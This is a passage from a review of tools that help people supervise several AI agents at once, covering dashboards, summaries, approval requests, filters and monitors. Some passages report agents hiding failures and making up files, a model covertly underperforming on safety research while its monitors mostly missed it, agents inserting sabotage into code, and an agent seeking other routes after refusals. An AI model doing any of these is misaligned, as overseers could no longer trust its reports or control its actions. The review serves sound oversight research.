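*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a display that highlights goals that come into conflict after the agents have begun work, as when a flight clashes with an evening show. The system pauses only the affected work and suggests repairs, with the likely cost and risk of each. This could help supervisors catch faults that they can see only by comparing two sessions, but Zhou has not yet tested it with users.

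### Showing each session's state

ParallelPilot's dashboard has a card for each task, sorted into columns for finished, running and upcoming work. Cards for running tasks are blue, and those for finished tasks stay green until the developer has checked them. If an agent needs an answer, its card blinks yellow and shows the question.

The developers' ratings of how well they noticed that an agent had finished, stalled or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19. Their sense of what each agent was working on improved less, from 4.00 to 5.06, and this change was not quite significant after correction. The dashboard seems to have helped more with noticing changes in an agent's status than with understanding its work.

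A dashboard also needs enough screen space. Scrolling on a small display made robots harder to supervise, and crowded status labels are hard to read from the corner of the eye.

*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits about three dozen projects on a laptop screen by giving each one a single progress bar. An agent that finishes a piece of work must submit a "receipt" with its supporting files. The program extends the dark part of the bar only after checking that the work is on the project's checklist and that the files match their recorded fingerprints. A lighter part marks work that an agent has only estimated.

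An agent therefore can't extend the dark bar without a file to back up its claim. But the receipt proves only that the file exists and hasn't changed. If the web shop's tests leave out returning customers, the receipt for passing them is still valid. About 30 members of Ye and colleagues' lab use the program every day, and the researchers plan a controlled comparison with an ordinary project table.

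### Ranking which session needs attention

When several sessions need the supervisor at once, the order in which they handle the requests can determine whether an answer comes in time. Suppose three requests are waiting and each takes three minutes. The first two are about a button's colour and a finished set of tests. The third is about a change to a shop's live prices, made five minutes ago, which the shop can reverse without harm only within ten minutes of making it. If the supervisor takes the requests in order of arrival, they finish checking the prices 14 minutes after the change, which is too late. If they start with the prices, they finish checking them eight minutes after the change. Ranking requests by urgency can therefore help the supervisor meet deadlines, but the total work still takes nine minutes.

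It also depends on knowing which sessions have a problem. ParallelPilot highlights a session when its agent asks a question, reports an error, finishes, or is inactive for a long time. An agent that is writing the wrong discount rule does none of these, so its card stays blue. *JarvisBench* (2026) tests assistants that might notice such problems. The assistant follows another agent's work and has to recognise when that work raises a doubt about what the user wants.

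An aid that looks helpful can also distract people from what matters. In the drone experiment, people kept rearranging the schedule while drones waited for help. A ranking is safer if it shows why a request is at the top and doesn't encourage the supervisor to keep adjusting it.

### Restoring context after a switch

ParallelPilot keeps the full record of each session, a medium-length account of changes and decisions, and a very short summary. A developer returning to a session can start with the summary and open the longer versions if needed. With the tool, ratings of how much switching disrupted developers' focus fell from 4.50 to 2.69, and ratings of the effort of manual bookkeeping fell from 4.63 to 2.50.

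Some developers felt that this convenience had a drawback. In their usual setup, each time they switched to an agent they had to work out what it was doing, which refreshed their memory. With an automatic overview they did this less often, and one described "giving up my internal representation" of the work. A supervisor who relies on the summaries may switch between agents faster but know less about the code when something goes wrong. Twenty-minute tasks are too short to show how well the logs work the next morning, when the developer has forgotten more.

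### Keeping attention during short waits

People also lose track of the work while waiting for a single agent. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's own. Sidecar lists decisions the agent made without being asked and suggests ideas to explore. The user can discuss them there without risk of changing the work in progress.

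Sixteen people made short videos or small web tools with and without Sidecar. The median wait was just over a minute in both cases. They spent 35 percent of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13 percent with it. They left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits without it and 7 of 63 with it. The median rating for fragmented attention fell from 6 to 3 out of 7. Six people discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. However, the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5, and some people found it tiring to consider suggestions several steps ahead of the agent.

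Everyone worked on one main task at a time, and Sidecar might reduce the number of sessions a person can supervise. The supervisor uses it to think about an agent while that agent runs, which is time they could otherwise spend on other agents. If the web shop's developer spent three of each session's 12 running minutes in Sidecar, each session would need six minutes of attention in every 15, and fan-out would drop from 5 to 2.5. That could be worthwhile for a risky change to the payment system, where an early correction matters more than the number of sessions.

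### What ParallelPilot did for output and control

The main results compare the same 16 developers with and without the tool:

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most sessions running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
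| Sessions they felt able to supervise in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 (not significant) |
| Success in redirecting agents, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 (not significant) |
| Trust in the output, out of 7 | 4.50 | 4.69 (not significant) |

The rate of finished tickets rose by 63 percent, while the peak number of sessions rose by 41 percent, so the gain probably came from more than running extra agents. The gain might have been larger with more than six tickets, because developers who finished early had nothing left to do. Fourteen of the 16 developers preferred ParallelPilot. The experiment tested the planner, log and dashboard together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

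Long and colleagues checked that each ticket reported as complete matched a real change in the code, but the developers didn't have to review that code. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers said there was no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose their tools without it. One developer noticed a tendency to keep moving forward and ask fewer follow-up questions.

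Finishing tickets faster leaves less time to check each one. A developer who finishes 0.272 tickets a minute has 3.7 minutes for all the work on each ticket, including planning and typing, compared with 2.2 minutes at 0.445 tickets a minute. The tool saves some of that time on work other than checking, but nobody measured whether it saves enough to keep the checks as thorough.

More finished work can also contain more faults. Suppose one ticket in five has a fault and the developer catches 80 percent of them. At the slower rate, 16 tickets an hour contain about 3.3 faults, of which 0.65 get through. At the faster rate, 27 tickets contain about 5.3 faults, and 1.07 get through. The developer would have to catch 88 percent to let through no more faults per hour than before, and the number of sessions doesn't measure how many faults they catch.

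### Checking the evidence

Judging took half of the web shop developer's three minutes and is the hardest part to speed up safely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Its normal display lists every step, with summaries and screenshots.

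In the first study, 12 people each ran three set tasks at the same time. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, 16 ended with a wrong result, even though a person was there to correct the agent. The mistakes were often small. One person believed a log that showed three items in a shopping basket when there were only two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and made an estimate. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

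Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Twelve people judged finished answers with each display.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
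| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the differences. People's explanations suggest that emphasis on the agent's process also played a part. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, although an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy down the wrong price. The flowchart emphasised the process most.

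For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full list of steps. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the normal display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. People took an average of 230 seconds to find errors with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the normal one. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 percent with the new display and 73 percent with the normal one.

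Judging from the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the normal display. People were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted with the other display, averaging 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the normal display. Both the time saved and the rise in confidence are uncertain because there were only 12 participants.

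The new display likely contributed to the confidence by putting a green tick beside every requirement the agent reported as met, including any it had got wrong. People might trust a tick more than a long log and be less inclined to look again. The researchers prepared the links and checklists by hand, and automatically generated ones could be worse.

Catching 13 of 24 errors is 54 percent. A team that required 80 percent would have to reject both displays even for a single agent, at least for questions like these. The researchers chose them because none could be settled from a single screenshot.

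A better display helps more with the easier job of finding a fact in a log. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (*AgentGUI*, 2026) asked eight people questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. Participants took 90 seconds per question with the AgentGUI display and 145 with an existing dashboard. They answered 93 percent correctly with AgentGUI and 80 percent with the dashboard, though part of that difference comes from one person who scored only 50 percent on the dashboard.

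AgentGUI also includes an automated manager that compares an agent's work with a list of criteria and sends it back if something is missing. In a test with small AI models, one check by the manager raised the share of completed work by up to 34 percentage points. The scoring program checked only whether the required files existed, so the test doesn't show whether their contents were right. Zhao and colleagues have not tested how well people correct running agents through AgentGUI.

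Researchers don't yet know whether records of an agent's steps help people review its code. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes a study in which reviewers would see the changed code alone, with the full record, or with selected evidence from it.

### Agent-written summaries

A 100-word summary takes about 25 seconds to read, compared with about 13 minutes for everything an agent writes during a typical task. For someone overseeing six sessions with one task each, that reduces the reading time from about 78 minutes to 2.5. But the model's summary determines which details the person sees, and it may make the work sound better than it is.

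*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents hid their failures, for example by reporting unsupported results or making up files. A supervisor who read only the agents' reports would think the work had gone better than it had.

Even a literally true summary can mislead. In the web shop, "All tests pass" would be true but would omit that no test covers returning customers. A more useful summary would include the agent's assumption that returning customers keep their old discount, with a link to the line of code that depends on it. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies particularly liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find.

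A summary that describes work as "verified" should also specify what the agent checked. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compared automatic labels with human judgements of whether agents had really verified their work. Agreement was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a further check, human annotators agreed with each other no better. Even people who read the full record disagreed about whether an agent had verified something, so a supervisor shouldn't rely on the word "verified" alone.

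*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a related finding about agents that operate computers. The method of oversight had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they could correct those actions. A supervisor therefore needs more than a good summary that reveals a problem.

### Fewer and clearer approval requests

With action approval, an agent can generate so many requests that people stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A short command that runs a script can look routine, but approving it allows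 everything in the script.

Software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also had trouble when they refused an agent's requests. After one developer refused several, the agent kept trying other routes, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was staying within the intended limit. The study suggests that requests should show whether the user can undo the action and give a stronger warning if they can't. It also warns that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or in a hurry, so a product shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as proof of trust.

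Batching related requests would reduce the switching. Suppose a supervisor with five sessions gets 200 requests a day in random order and needs 50 seconds to recall the task each time. Recalling tasks would take 2 hours and 47 minutes a day, or about 17 minutes if related requests came in batches of ten. But an agent may have to wait while a batch fills, and a supervisor who approves ten changes with one click could easily overlook a harmful one. Batches therefore suit changes that the agent has prepared but not yet put into effect.

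A batch of requests can also reveal a danger that no single request shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes linking each request to earlier actions and their combined consequences. For example, it may be fine for an agent to read the customer database or to send an email, but not to do one after the other.

A supervisor can also approve a whole plan at the start. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and file changes usually come with the most information, while requests to run a command, which are much more common, are often a single line. Approving a plan does not protect the supervisor if the agent departs from it or carries it out badly.

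### Automated filters

A filter decides which requests or results the supervisor sees at all. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often let users choose only between answering repeated requests themselves and having a language model review them, with little user control over how the model decides.

If the supervisor sees only what the filter forwards, then

share of faults caught = share of faults forwarded × share of forwarded faults that the supervisor catches.

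The earlier supervisor sees 200 requests a day, one in 400 of them harmful, and catches 70 percent of the harmful ones. If a filter forwards 90 percent of the harmful requests and 5 percent of the harmless ones, the supervisor sees about ten requests a day, and about one in 23 is harmful. With more time for each request and harmful ones less rare, the supervisor might catch 85 percent of the harmful requests they see. The filter and supervisor together would then catch about 77 percent of all harmful requests (0.9 × 0.85), up from 70 percent.

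If the filter forwards only 60 percent of the harmful requests, the filter and supervisor together catch 51 percent. The supervisor can't make up the difference by being more careful, because the other 40 percent never reach them. In this example, the filter has to forward at least 82 percent of harmful requests to improve on the supervisor working alone. A team measuring the combined rate must also insert its seeded faults before the filter, because inserting them afterwards tests only the supervisor.

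*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems failed to stop some agents from exceeding their permissions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. A human supervisor would be most useful in ambiguous cases like these.

Some faults involve no forbidden action. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research without admitting it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and a supervisor who waited for their alarms would have too, since an agent making a poor effort can look very much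 like one with a hard task.

A monitor can do better if it examines more than one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access.

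If a monitor only adds warnings and the supervisor still sees everything, the supervisor can still catch what the monitor misses, but people may ignore the warnings or relax when there are none. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56 percent accepted the malicious code. Some said they hadn't given the alerts much thought.

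### Supporting the supervisor's judgement

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools aren't enough because supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. People get less practice at doing the work themselves, and routine approvals tire them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If tired users approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, agents trained on those approvals may learn to produce more of it.

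Some of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals deliberately slow the supervisor down. In the web shop, the developer might have to write down what a returning customer should pay before seeing the agent's answer, or name the assumption that an approval depends on. Adding 30 seconds to every interaction would cut simple fan-out from 5 to 4.4, while adding it to one interaction in ten would cut it only to 4.9, so it makes sense to reserve such steps for decisions that could do real harm. They also recommend giving agents clear limits, reviewing related changes together, and using automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement.

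Organisations could watch for signs that a supervisor has stopped checking properly, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or the supervisor no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. Seeded faults give more direct evidence, and a missed one could trigger a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to score well. A supervisor judged by review time could leave each request open for longer.

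The other proposals concern training, working hours and roles. Supervisors would regularly do the underlying work without AI, take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long runs with colleagues. Nobody would approve work if they benefited from its approval. A web shop that paid its developers per closed ticket, for example, would reward them for approving quickly.

Breaks, rotation and separate roles work even when supervisors don't realise that their judgement is slipping. But when people share a long run, each new person has to learn what the agent has done so far. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other kinds of automation and have not tested their proposals as a set. They also mention early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so an organisation might have to require features that its supervisors would rather switch off.

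The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Job it relieves | Measured effect | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParallelPilot | Planning, noticing, ranking and recalling | 63% more tickets per minute, and peak sessions up from 2.31 to 3.25 | Faults caught, and the effect of each part |
| Specification linked to the agent's steps | Checking evidence | Errors found 15% faster, about 54% caught with either display, more confidence in missed errors | Several sessions at once, and automatically prepared checklists |
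| Sidecar | Staying with a task during short waits | Waiting time in other tabs down from 35% to 13%, mental demand up from 2.5 to 5 out of 7 | Share of faults caught, and several sessions at once |
| AgentGUI | Finding facts in a log | 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and 93% right instead of 80% | Judging the quality of work, and live correction by people |
| Project Progress Desk | Seeing the progress of many projects | None, though about 30 people use it daily | Any comparison with other tools |
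| OrchVis | Spotting conflicts between agents | None | Any use by supervisors |
| Monitor warnings | Noticing suspicious work | 56% of developers still accepted malicious code | How the effect changes with more sessions |
| Mitchell and colleagues' proposals | Keeping judgement sharp | None as a set | Faults caught, and the time they cost |
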